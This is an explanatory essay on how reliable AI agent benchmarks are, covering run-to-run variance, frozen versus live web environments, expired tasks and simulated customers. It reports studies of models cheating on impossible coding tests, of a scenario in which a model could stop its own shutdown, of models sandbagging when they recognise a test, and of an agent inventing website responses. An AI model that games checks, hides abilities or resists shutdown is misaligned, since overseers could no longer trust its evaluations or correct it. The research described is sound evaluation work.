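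Repeating the test won't remove this effect. If one team always uses a small machine and another always uses a large one, both will get steady scores, but the second team's will be higher. Neither team is wrong, since which limit is realistic depends on the computers customers own. Anthropic suggests that benchmark designers specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, chosen so that the score is about the same at either. The effect also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory added only 1.54 points.

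Time limits can also make scores vary, because an agent completes fewer steps before time runs out when the model's server is slow. Anthropic's engineers noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably for this reason, though they haven't measured the effect formally. They recommend running a test at several times on several days, and being skeptical of leads under three points unless the setups are documented and match.

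Infrastructure trouble sometimes prevents part of a test from running. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that scored 70% on those 477 problems could have scored anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500.

Silent updates to a hosted model are harder to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of each harness and the name of each model, but the provider chose which build ran under that name, so they could only look for signs of a change. The first and second halves of one set of runs had the same average to four decimal places.

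Podivilov and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on their quality index when they hosted it themselves and 60.6 through an outside provider, a gap about seven times the run-to-run standard deviation. But the provider's copy did better on the automatic checks, scoring 81% against 73%. They don't establish the cause. Another model, Kimi K2.6, came last in their ranking largely because software at the provider garbled its commands.

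### How much do more runs help?

Extra runs reduce only one of two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and an agent attempts each one k times. The agent's true success rate differs from task to task, and the variance of those rates is the between-task variance, B. On any one task with success rate p, a single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over all tasks is the within-task variance, W. If the tasks are a random sample from some larger domain and the runs are independent, then

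variance of the average score = B/n + W/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this. The first term comes from the choice of tasks and doesn't depend on k. For a claim about these particular tasks, that choice doesn't matter, so the first term drops out and leaves W/(nk).

Take 100 tasks with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10. For pass-or-fail results the two add up to the average score times one minus the average score, so these values describe an agent that succeeds half the time. The value of W is realistic, since a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a W of about 0.11. The standard errors in percentage points are:

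| Tasks and runs | Claim about the whole domain | Claim about these tasks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 3.9 | 0 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Running each task ten times makes the score on these tasks about three times as precise, but it hardly improves the estimate for the domain as a whole. To measure performance across the domain, a tester with money for 1,000 attempts should use 1,000 different tasks, if they exist. Good tasks are expensive to write, which is one reason testers repeat the ones they have. Related tasks also add less information than unrelated ones. AgentLens has 32 test points but only 16 scenarios, so it gives a less precise estimate of performance on coding work in general than 32 unrelated tasks would.

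NIST bases its statistical advice on this distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. The two may have nearly the same estimate but need different error ranges, and testers often report one without saying which they mean. In the example above, a standard error of 5 points on the 50% score overstates the uncertainty about these 100 tasks, while 3.2 points understates the uncertainty about "coding ability" in general. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

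Keller and colleagues also recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It often gives narrower error ranges but requires more assumptions about the data. They tried it on 22 models and three sets of questions. The models averaged 83% on both of two groups of logic puzzles. On puzzles about tables of penguins, the questions differed a lot from each other, and the models tended to get the same question right or wrong every time. Puzzles about faulty arguments were more alike, but the models answered each one less consistently. All of these were written questions, and agent tasks involve longer runs that leave more room for inconsistency.

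Even generalized accuracy only covers questions like those in the benchmark. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka trained and scored their programs on flights from 2005 and 2006. When they tried the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained.

### At least once, or every time?

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University point out that two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. An owner can learn which tasks to keep away from an agent that always fails on the same ones, but has to check everything done by an agent that fails on different tasks each time.

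Pass@k and pass^k make this difference visible. If an agent completes one task 70% of the time, its chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) is 99.8%, and its chance of five successes (pass^5) is 16.8%. But an average of 70% over many tasks doesn't imply these numbers, as the first two rows here show:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
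| Invented: always passes 70% of tasks, never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GLM-5.1 on AgentLens | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |

Real agents fall somewhere between the two invented ones. To estimate the measures, a tester runs each task m times, counts the c successes and calculates the share of possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success (for pass@k) or only successes (for pass^k). For pass^k that share is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is right on average but can be far off for a single task. For example, seven successes in ten runs give a pass^5 of 21/252, or 8.3%, about half the 16.8% that a true success rate of 70% implies.

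The right measure depends on the consequences of failure. A shop owner who lets an agent change customers' addresses unsupervised needs something like pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try five versions of some code and reliably identify one that works. In the flight task, keeping the best of three attempts that obeyed the rules raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to a larger model. But three attempts were far too few to establish which harness was best.

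Pass@k is also the natural measure for an attacker who needs to break in only once. However, it assumes that every attempt starts afresh, which is true in a test mainly because someone resets the environment. In a real network, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders, so five attempts might give the attacker little more chance of success than one.

### Agreement within an error range

Even under ideal conditions, a second team will rarely get exactly the same score. If the score on a 500-task run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs by the same team on the same machines will produce the same number of passes only about 4% of the time. Deterministic servers would make matches more frequent, but most testers don't control the servers, and a matching score would still reflect only one arbitrary run.

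A stated error range is much easier to match than an exact score, but a second team can still fall outside it. Suppose two teams each run the benchmark ten times and compare averages. If their setups are equivalent, the averages should be within 1.3 points of each other 19 times out of 20. If the gap were four points, the teams could conclude that their setups differ and start by comparing memory limits, harness settings and run dates.

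A score's error range has to include whatever could reasonably differ between teams. Ten runs on one machine in one afternoon measure repeatability, and an error range based on them will be too narrow for a team with different hardware. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, moderate differences in resources moved the score by almost two points, more than the 1.3 points that run-to-run variation can explain. A team that wants others to reproduce its result should therefore spread its ten runs over several days and several plausible machine sizes. This will widen its error range and make other teams' scores more likely to fall inside it.

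## How do frozen and live environments distort the result?

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck but can't correct a test that rewards the wrong thing. In a frozen environment, an agent can pass by repeating steps that worked before, and a fixed checker can accept bad work or reject good work. On live websites, tasks expire, sites block automated visitors, and an agent can sometimes look up an answer that the tester expected it to work out.

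### A program that never sees the screen

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built an agent that can't see the screen. For each task, they recorded the clicks and keystrokes of a successful run by a leading model, and a script of about one megabyte repeated them in order. They tested it on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks; MobileWorld, which uses phone apps; and DigiWorld, their own set of phone apps, which varies the user's data, the look of the app and the starting screen.

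| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the recordings | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Blind replay | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The script's half-point lead on OSWorld amounts to about two of its 369 tasks, too few to count as a win. But even a tie is a problem for a benchmark meant to test whether an agent can use a computer. The lead on MobileWorld is larger, but it comes from only 96 of the 201 tasks. D'Oro and colleagues dropped the rest, mostly because those tasks needed outside services or ran on server software that kept failing. On DigiWorld, the script still completed a few simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

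The script can beat the model that made the recordings because it replays only the successes. Suppose the model gets k tries at each task and a successful recording works every time it is replayed. The script then succeeds on every task the model solved at least once, so its expected success rate across all tasks equals the model's pass@k. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each task on a single try, five tries give the script an expected success rate of about 92%. With enough tries the rate approaches 100%, as long as the model has some chance on each task.

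The proof assumes that the environment always responds the same way, that each task starts from the same state, and that the tries are independent. It also assumes that someone knows which tries succeeded. Real benchmarks meet these conditions only roughly. For example, some MobileWorld tasks use the live internet.

D'Oro and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that pass@k on a static benchmark measures the capacity to memorise and not the agent's capability. The model and the script score the same, but their scores are evidence of different things. A model that passes an unfamiliar task once in five tries had to work out the steps from what it saw, while the script just copies them. The experiment does establish that one can't tell from the score which of these happened. If successful runs on these tasks got into a model's training data, the model could score well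 by remembering them, and the result would look the same. D'Oro and colleagues accept that the tasks themselves test real abilities, but they want designers to vary the environments around them.

A frozen setup can also be unrepresentative even if the agent has memorised nothing. On DigiWorld, Claude Opus 4.6's success rates were 16 percentage points apart on average when two configurations differed only in visual theme, and 17 points apart when they differed only in user data. Some of that is chance variation between runs, but a benchmark with one theme and one set of data will make some tasks look easier than they generally are and others harder. Repeating the runs doesn't correct this. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, D'Oro and colleagues calculated 95% error ranges that counted only run-to-run variation, and these contained the true score 17% of the time. When the ranges also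 covered differences between configurations and between tasks, they contained it 95% of the time.

### Fixes that pass the tests

An agent that works out its own solution may still satisfy only the checker. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) METR recruited four maintainers, who look after three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 fixes by five AI models. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

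The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Without the correction, the gap in scores was 35 points.

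The 68% acceptance rate for human fixes is based on only 47 fixes, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error ranges don't include this uncertainty. Even dividing the models' acceptance rates by 54% would leave them below the models' automatic scores, since the uncorrected rates were only a third to a half of those scores. A maintainer may also have recognised an old human fix, which would raise the human rate and make the models look worse. In addition, the reviewers worked without the automatic checks that they would normally run on new code.

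Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Whether the working fixes count as failures depends on the claim being made about the agent. A shop owner who needs her checkout page working by noon may not mind ugly code, but someone who has to maintain it for ten years will.

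The gap also seemed to widen by almost ten points a year, but METR treats this as weak evidence. When it kept only the models that were the best at their release, the estimate fell to about four points a year, with a standard error of twelve. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better with maintainers.

Each agent had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, while human developers normally revise their work several times, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The automatic score overstates how useful an unreviewed fix is, but the agents might write better code after a maintainer told them what was wrong.

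Real work is also messier than a benchmark in ways other than needing a maintainer's acceptance. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people leave things out of real requests and that unplanned situations arise in real settings, and designers can simulate only part of this. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, and each addressed a written report of a specific fault. An agent that has to find out what the customer wants, or coordinate with a colleague who is rewriting the same file, might lose much more than 24 points, or it might lose less if it can ask questions. METR changed the grader but kept the same tasks, so its study can't settle this.

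### How a frozen test can understate ability

Fixed tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a software project's tests often check one particular change, so they may reject another solution that works. For example, a test may require the exact error message that the original programmer chose. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed fixes for 27 issues that had failed the tests and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one case.

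The errors look larger in *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MiniWeb, a set of 65 imitation websites that run on one local server and start every session from the same state. Fixed rules grade each attempt from the server's records, and a language model grades it separately. To check both graders, a person judged 120 attempts without seeing either verdict. The published counts cover 3,759 attempts on an early version of the tasks, and the fixed rules passed 35% of them. If the person's verdicts hold for the unreviewed attempts, the true pass rate was about 45%.

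That estimate is uncertain. More than half of the difference comes from three attempts that both graders marked as failures and the person marked as passes. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also corrected several checks afterwards. But an error of even five points in one direction would matter, because it would recur in every run of the test.

Frozen pages can also cause an agent to fail when it takes a sensible route. Mind2Web, a widely used collection of web tasks, originally stored parts of real websites for agents to use offline. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, note that an agent can't explore sites stored this way and has to follow the path a person took when recording the task. If it looks for an order under "Help" instead of "My account", it may need a page that nobody saved.

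Some frozen environments don't work. D'Oro and colleagues found that eight of MobileWorld's shopping tasks failed in every run of every model they tried, with the same message about missing data. They attributed the failures to the app and excluded the tasks. Counting these tasks would underestimate every model's ability.

### Tasks that expire

Live sites don't tie an agent to a saved path, but the tasks go out of date. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks at random from the 2023 Mind2Web dataset and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. If a constant share of the remaining tasks expired each year for about two years, that share would be roughly 27%. Fewer than 47% must have become impossible, because that figure includes tasks an agent could still complete by a new route.

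WebVoyager is a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) report that more than 75 of these tasks contain fixed dates. One asks for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, which no agent can now book. Testers usually move such dates forward, but by different amounts. The developers of one agent added eight months, and Pham-Dinh and colleagues added three years to the dates in 64 tasks. The choice affects difficulty, since an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time.

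Testers also delete tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed 48 that earlier teams had treated as impossible, 43 on a site that blocked them and 16 with outdated wording. One of their agents scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the remaining 536, so the deletions alone raised its score by nine points. They chose which tasks to delete without regard to which ones their agents had solved, and they warn readers not to compare the result with scores on the full set. The automatic judge had accepted the agent's work on 17 of the 107 deleted tasks, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge was wrong.

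Other teams have made different choices, as these results from the audit by Akkil and colleagues show:

| Agent | Tasks used | How the testers counted bot checks | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | As failures | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | Unknown | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Unknown | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Unknown | 89% |
| Operator | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. If the agent had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been about 81%. Skyvern's developers also made some tasks easier. They changed one task from finding a cookie recipe with a five-star rating to finding one with at least 4.5 stars, which takes much less searching.

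Akkil and colleagues then wrote their own version of WebVoyager and tested OpenAI's agent Operator on it. Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original. The 18-point gap doesn't measure how much the original figure was inflated, because the new version leaves out many easy tasks and agents fail a task if they find the answer on a different website from the one named. Several of the new version's designers work for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent. Xue and colleagues measured 61% for Operator on their new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, but its tasks differ from those in both versions of WebVoyager.

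Expired tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks in a live benchmark, and a fifth of the tasks, easy and hard alike, become impossible over the next year. The same agent would now score 48%. A better agent that solves 70% of the tasks that still work would score 56%. Readers comparing that with the 60% published a year earlier would think that agents had got worse.

*CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several live websites, recommends publishing the test date with the score. Its developers also try to write and run each task within about a week. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises to regularly check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, number every revised version of its benchmark and archive the old ones. This is worth doing because readers can then find out what an old score referred to, although the archive doesn't contain the websites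 themselves.

Waiting for websites to change is also a difficult way to measure how well agents cope with change. Websites change so slowly that a tester would need to repeat the experiment over a long period, which *TimeWarp* calls impractical, and the correct answers could change in the meantime.

### Blocked visitors and easy answers

A live site can also block agents. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran WebVoyager, the agent reported a bot check at the end of 93% of attempts on the Cambridge Dictionary site, compared with at most 2.4% on each of the other 14 sites. A low score on the dictionary tasks is therefore almost no evidence about whether an agent can use a dictionary.

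They also noticed that bot checks became more frequent as more requests came from one internet address, so on Online-Mind2Web they left two minutes between attempts on the same site. Repeating runs can therefore make the test harder. A team that runs ten attempts in an hour may face more bot checks than a team that spreads them over a week.

A blocked attempt should count as a failure if the claim is about what customers will experience, because a customer whose agent can't get past the bot check doesn't get her order. If the claim is about what the model could do with a little help, the attempt shouldn't count as a failure, since a person could clear the check in seconds. Kapoor and colleagues call such obstacles incidental to the ability under test. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve the puzzle, and they allow a second attempt only when the fault lies outside the agent. Pham-Dinh and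 colleagues never get past a bot check and remove the worst sites instead. Each rule is defensible, but scores from tests with different rules shouldn't be ranked together.

Results on live sites also depend on where and when a test runs. The sports site ESPN may show or hide ice hockey on its home page depending on the visitor's country, and European visitors often have to respond to a cookie notice first. WebVoyager includes a request for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now", which has different answers at noon and at midnight. Akkil and colleagues changed it to locksmiths open at 10 a.m. and recommend running every test from a US address. For most of the evaluations in their audit, the test location isn't reported.

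The open web can also make a task too easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that makes one Google query, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. About half of WebVoyager's tasks therefore don't require an agent to operate the website. Searching is a good method for a customer who wants a fact, but it keeps a tester from measuring whether the agent can fill in forms and set filters, so Xue and colleagues told the agents in their main tests not to use Google.

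Some agents answer without searching. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent entered in a competition to find information on live websites. In one development run, the agent met a bot check and answered from memory. In another, the model invented a series of steps, including the website's responses, and submitted an answer before it had seen any data. Han also found that some of the official answers no longer matched the websites, so an agent would fail if it read the current page correctly but could pass if it remembered an old figure.

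### When a model recognises the test

A model may detect that an environment is artificial, perhaps because the code is too tidy or the situation seems designed to elicit misbehaviour. It could then behave better than usual, or hide an ability that it would use elsewhere. This is most worrying in tests of dangerous behaviour, where a good result might mean only that the model detected the test.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, working with Anthropic, proposed a way to measure how artificial a test looks. They studied Petri, a tool in which one language model audits another by inventing a situation and observing how the other behaves in it. A language model acting as judge reads one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and has to say which is real. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which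 the judge picks the audit. If audits were indistinguishable from real use, the rate would be about 50%.

When Kissane and colleagues asked a model whether a single transcript looked real, it sometimes classified real work with high confidence as a test. Comparing pairs of transcripts avoids this problem.

To see whether the model under audit would cheat, the auditor in the main experiment gave it coding jobs with a test that no correct program could pass, and told it not to alter the tests. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented the situations from scratch, and 32.8% when it could borrow instructions, tool descriptions and code from real products. Even at the higher rate, the judge identified the audit about two times in three.

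The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in them, but the error bars were wide. These results don't show that recognising a test is harmless. Kissane and colleagues say a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test, and a win rate of 33% may be too low to create any real doubt.

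Using real materials also helped little in more dramatic scenarios. In one, the model learned that its operators were about to shut it down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. A more plausible story raised it to 15%, and adding the materials raised it to 19%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations when they involved harmful requests. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because a request to break into a network may look like a test no matter how realistic the copy of the network is.

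The measure depends heavily on the real transcripts used for comparison. Kissane and colleagues had two sets of only 25 to 30 transcripts each, and one set came entirely from the first author's own work. They also studied what models choose to do rather than what they can do. Testers could apply the same method to capability tests if they had records of similar real work. Coding companies have many such records, but few people can supply real transcripts for a test such as an AI agent attacking a hospital.

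Recognising a test doesn't give an agent abilities that it lacks, which is a good reply to the worry that agents may recognise capability tests. An agent that breaks into a well-defended copy of a network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew that the network was a copy. Kapoor and colleagues look for the best that an agent can do under favourable conditions, because abilities that are rare or expensive now may soon be common. A single success can be enough for that purpose.

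The reply works only for genuine successes. The blind replay script succeeded on 71% of OSWorld without being able to use a computer in any useful sense, so a tester has to rule out memorised steps and faulty checkers before treating a pass as proof. Success against a copy with no defenders also proves less than success against one with defenders. Failures remain ambiguous because the model may have been unable to do the task or may have held back. A regulator who wants to show that a model is dangerous can therefore worry less about the model recognising the test than one who wants to show it is safe.

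### Tests that reach real organisations

Letting agents act in the real world can make them less likely to have memorised a test or to recognise it as one, but it also exposes other people to some risk. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

Testers can limit the damage in a shopping test fairly easily by blocking the final order, as ClawBench does. A hacking agent, however, can do harm at almost any step, often through an action its testers didn't foresee, so there may be no single request to block. People can watch the agent and intervene, as the operators of one benchmark on live phones do, according to D'Oro and colleagues. But a person can follow only a limited number of runs at once, and a fast agent may act before anyone understands what it is doing.

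Cutting the test off from the internet protects outsiders as long as the barrier holds, but it also removes the documentation, software and live targets that a real attacker would have. An agent's failure under these conditions is therefore weaker evidence of safety. Halting the tests also protects outsiders, but until they resume, regulators and customers have to rely on older results for models that may have changed.

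## Which test designs try to keep both properties?

Test designers can fix one part of an environment and let another vary, so the agent faces some of the difficulty of a real setting and another team can still repeat the test. Six designs do this, and they differ mainly in which features of a real setting they leave out.

### Copies of websites

In WebArena's replicas of websites, only the agent varies between runs. *SkillWeaver* (2025) reports that WebArena has 812 tasks on five kinds of site: a shop, a forum, a platform for software projects, a content-management system and a map. In one task from Zhou and colleagues, the agent looks up art museums in Pittsburgh, plans a route between them and writes the route into a file on another site.

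A later release, WebArena-Verified, keeps the same sites and improves the scoring. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it has audited tasks and reference answers, graders that always give the same verdict on the same output, and version control for the benchmark data. These changes make the scores more trustworthy but don't make the sites more realistic.

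Some tasks are almost impossible to test without a copy of a website. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses WebArena's sites for tedious jobs such as collecting information from many pages. On a live shop, product listings and review counts change so often that the correct answer would soon be out of date.

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) has 112 tasks on 11 sites modelled on well-known ones, including Amazon, Airbnb and Uber. Every price, stock level, message and date is fixed. Each site stores the agent's changes in the browser, and when the agent finishes, a program compares the stored data with the starting data. The agent passes only if every required change matches exactly. If the task asks for information, a language model marks the answer against a rubric. People given three minutes per task passed 96% of the tasks, so few of the tasks can be broken or impossible to understand.

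REAL also lets a tester introduce controlled faults. Settings can slow the site down, change the price of a ride or stop the ride-hailing site from finding a driver. Every agent then meets the same fault, which isn't possible on a live site.

Garg and colleagues removed logins and CAPTCHAs from REAL, though these are two of the things that most often stop agents on real sites. The shop's data sits in the agent's own browser, so no other customer can buy the last item before the agent does. REAL also lets some agents run their own code inside the page, so an agent could in principle write the expected order straight into the browser's storage without using the shop, and the checker would accept it.

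Building copies of websites by hand is slow. *WebAnything* (2026) describes software that rebuilds a site automatically from what a browser can observe. The software also checks its own work, but it can miss differences between the copy and the original. When it does find a mismatch, the cause may be a faulty copy or too little observation of the real site. For example, if the software never tried to edit a shipped order on a shop's site, it would have no record that the site blocks such edits. The copy might then look perfect but let an agent make them.

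### Stored documents and replayed news

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests search agents on 830 questions using a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, according to *CORE* (2026). Some documents support the answers, and others are "hard negatives", which resemble useful documents but don't help. The agent searches, reads and gives a short answer, which the tester compares with a reference answer. A given query always returns the same results, so only the agent's choices vary.

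Testers can then change one component at a time. BrowseComp-Plus reports that giving GPT-5 a stronger search tool raised its accuracy to 70.1% and reduced the number of searches it needed.

A stored copy of the web has to include the pages as well as the search results. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) lets an agent search such a copy and returns the stored version of any page the agent opens. If the agent opened the live page instead, it might find different text or no page at all.

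A fixed collection can be much easier to search than the web. BrowseComp-Plus has about 120 documents per question. *CORE* also tests the BrowseComp-Plus questions on a general web collection of 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as in BrowseComp-Plus's own collection. Other people had assembled the larger collection for a different purpose, which removes the suspicion that the designers tailored it to the questions. It still leaves out pages that change, sites that block the agent and spam written after the collection date.

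Some evidence from training suggests that these omissions matter. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), small agents trained on stored or simulated web data did consistently worse than agents trained with live search. However, the agents also differed in other ways, and stored or simulated data could still be good for testing even if it is worse for training.

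A stored collection can also change during the test, if the designer releases the documents in order. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. The agent has 330 questions about events in that period, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister. It starts with about 7.1 million older articles, and another 244,000 arrive over the simulated days. The agent can search the news so far, submit or revise a forecast, and move on to the next day. Once a question is settled, the agent learns the answer.

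A forecast gives a probability to each outcome that the agent thinks possible. If p(o) is the probability of outcome o, and y is what happened, then the score for a question is

1 − [(p(y) − 1)² + the sum of p(o)² over the wrong outcomes]

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and 0.3 to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.75. An agent that makes no forecast scores 0, and one that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1. This scoring rewards agents for reporting their actual confidence. It isn't entirely mechanical, because a language model decides whether the agent's wording matches the true outcome.

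Every agent gets the same real surprises on the same days. Goel and colleagues could also repeat the three months under different conditions. GPT-5.5's top answer was right 24.8% of the time with daily news and 17.9% when no new articles arrived. When it answered each question separately, one day before the outcome, it was right 31.2% of the time. So the agent benefited from the news but didn't make full use of it. A live trial could not have separated these effects, because it can't repeat the same three months.

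However, the agent can't affect anything. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting because a forecast doesn't change the recorded events. A replay of last month's messages to a shop would stop working as soon as the agent did something new. If the agent offered a refund that the original employee had refused, the recorded customer would go on complaining about the refusal. Somebody would have to invent a new reply for her, which would turn the replay into a simulation.

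### A shop with 50 seeds

Designers can also write a program that generates many versions of a task. D'Oro and colleagues did this in DigiWorld, where the varied screens made the blind replay script fail. DigiWorld has 15 phone apps and 387 task templates, such as sending a given amount of money to a given person. Each app has about ten sets of user data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. Combined with the task details, these allow over 3.2 million configurations. A program scores each run by checking the app's database for the required changes.

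Nobody could check 3.2 million configurations by hand, so DigiWorld's software tests them before any agent runs. It checks that the names and amounts in the task match the user's data, that the task is possible (for example, that the user has enough money for the transfer), and that it isn't already done. Without these checks, a random generator would produce some tasks that every agent fails and some that an agent passes by doing nothing.

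In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four collections of websites about invented organisations, events and studies, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites in total. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, then ran each remaining question under two conditions. The articles were identical in both, except that one condition added a false article at the top of the first search results. With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Researchers could not run this comparison on the real web, because they could not insert one false article at the top of the search results and hold everything else constant.

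Shah and Ozgur want outsiders to be able to recreate identical worlds and search rankings, but the seed alone may not be enough. It fixes a world's identifier and timeline, but GPT-5 wrote the content, and a hosted model may write something different next time. Another team would be safer with a stored copy of the articles. Invented worlds also remove a useful clue, because an agent on the real web might recognise a newspaper it has good reason to trust.

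The same method works for the shop from earlier sections. Suppose a customer wants her latest order sent to a new address, and wants a lamp added if it costs no more than $40. A seed determines the price, the stock and the customer's behaviour. The tester uses seeds 1 to 50, and four of them might give:

| Seed | Lamp price | In stock | Customer's behaviour | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
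| 1 | $34 | 2 | Gives the full address at once | New address, lamp added |
| 2 | $46 | 3 | Leaves out the flat number until asked | New address with flat number, no lamp |
| 3 | $38 | 0 | Gives the full address at once | New address, no lamp, customer informed |
| 4 | $44 | 1 | Raises her limit to $45 when told the price | New address, lamp added |

The program works out the correct result from the numbers it used to build each shop, so it can score all 50 runs by rule. Another team that runs the program with seeds 1 to 50 gets the same 50 shops. The agent isn't told which shop it is in, so it has to look up the price and the stock and check whether the address is complete. A script recorded on seed 1 would buy a $46 lamp on seed 2 and send it to a building without a flat number.

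If the program draws a new random number whenever the agent does something, an agent that asks one extra question will shift every later draw. It might find the lamp out of stock when another agent, on the same seed, finds two in stock. The program should therefore draw all the values before the run starts. The customer's replies should also come from a script, because when a language model plays the customer, the seed fixes her instructions but usually not her words.

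If the tester publishes all 50 seeds, developers can train on the answers. It is better to publish the program with some practice seeds and keep the test seeds secret. To prove later that she didn't pick seeds to favour one agent, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the secret list before the test. Anyone can compute this short code from the list, but nobody can feasibly recover the list from the code if the seeds are long random numbers. After the test, she releases the seeds so that others can repeat the runs, and draws new ones for next time.

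Secret seeds prevent memorisation only if there are many possible shops. With 21 prices, four stock levels and six customer scripts, there are only 504, and a developer could store a successful recording for each. Adding 1,000 possible addresses raises the number to 504,000. Even then, a developer can train an agent on the program. The agent would learn that customers always follow one of six scripts, which real customers don't do.

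### Simulated customers

τ-bench gets more varied customers by letting a language model play them. The task, the shop's policies and the starting database are fixed. The conversation varies, because both the customer and the agent can word things differently in each run. According to Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, it has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent passes if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and its messages contain the required information, which a program checks by matching text.

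An agent's score on τ-bench depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer model. The agent passed 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two teams testing GPT-4o could therefore report scores about nine points apart just by using different customer models.

They then compared simulated customers with people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never passed in five simulated runs to tasks it had always passed. This choice made the average pass rate with simulated customers 50%. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%. The gaps at some levels were larger and went in both directions. With these participants, the agent passed 30.8% of attempts at the hardest level, where it had passed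 none in simulation, and 39.0% at the level where it had passed 60%.

Selection probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of passing a task will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time, and such a task would look easier on the next attempt with any customer. Selection can't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, though that figure is based on only three tasks.

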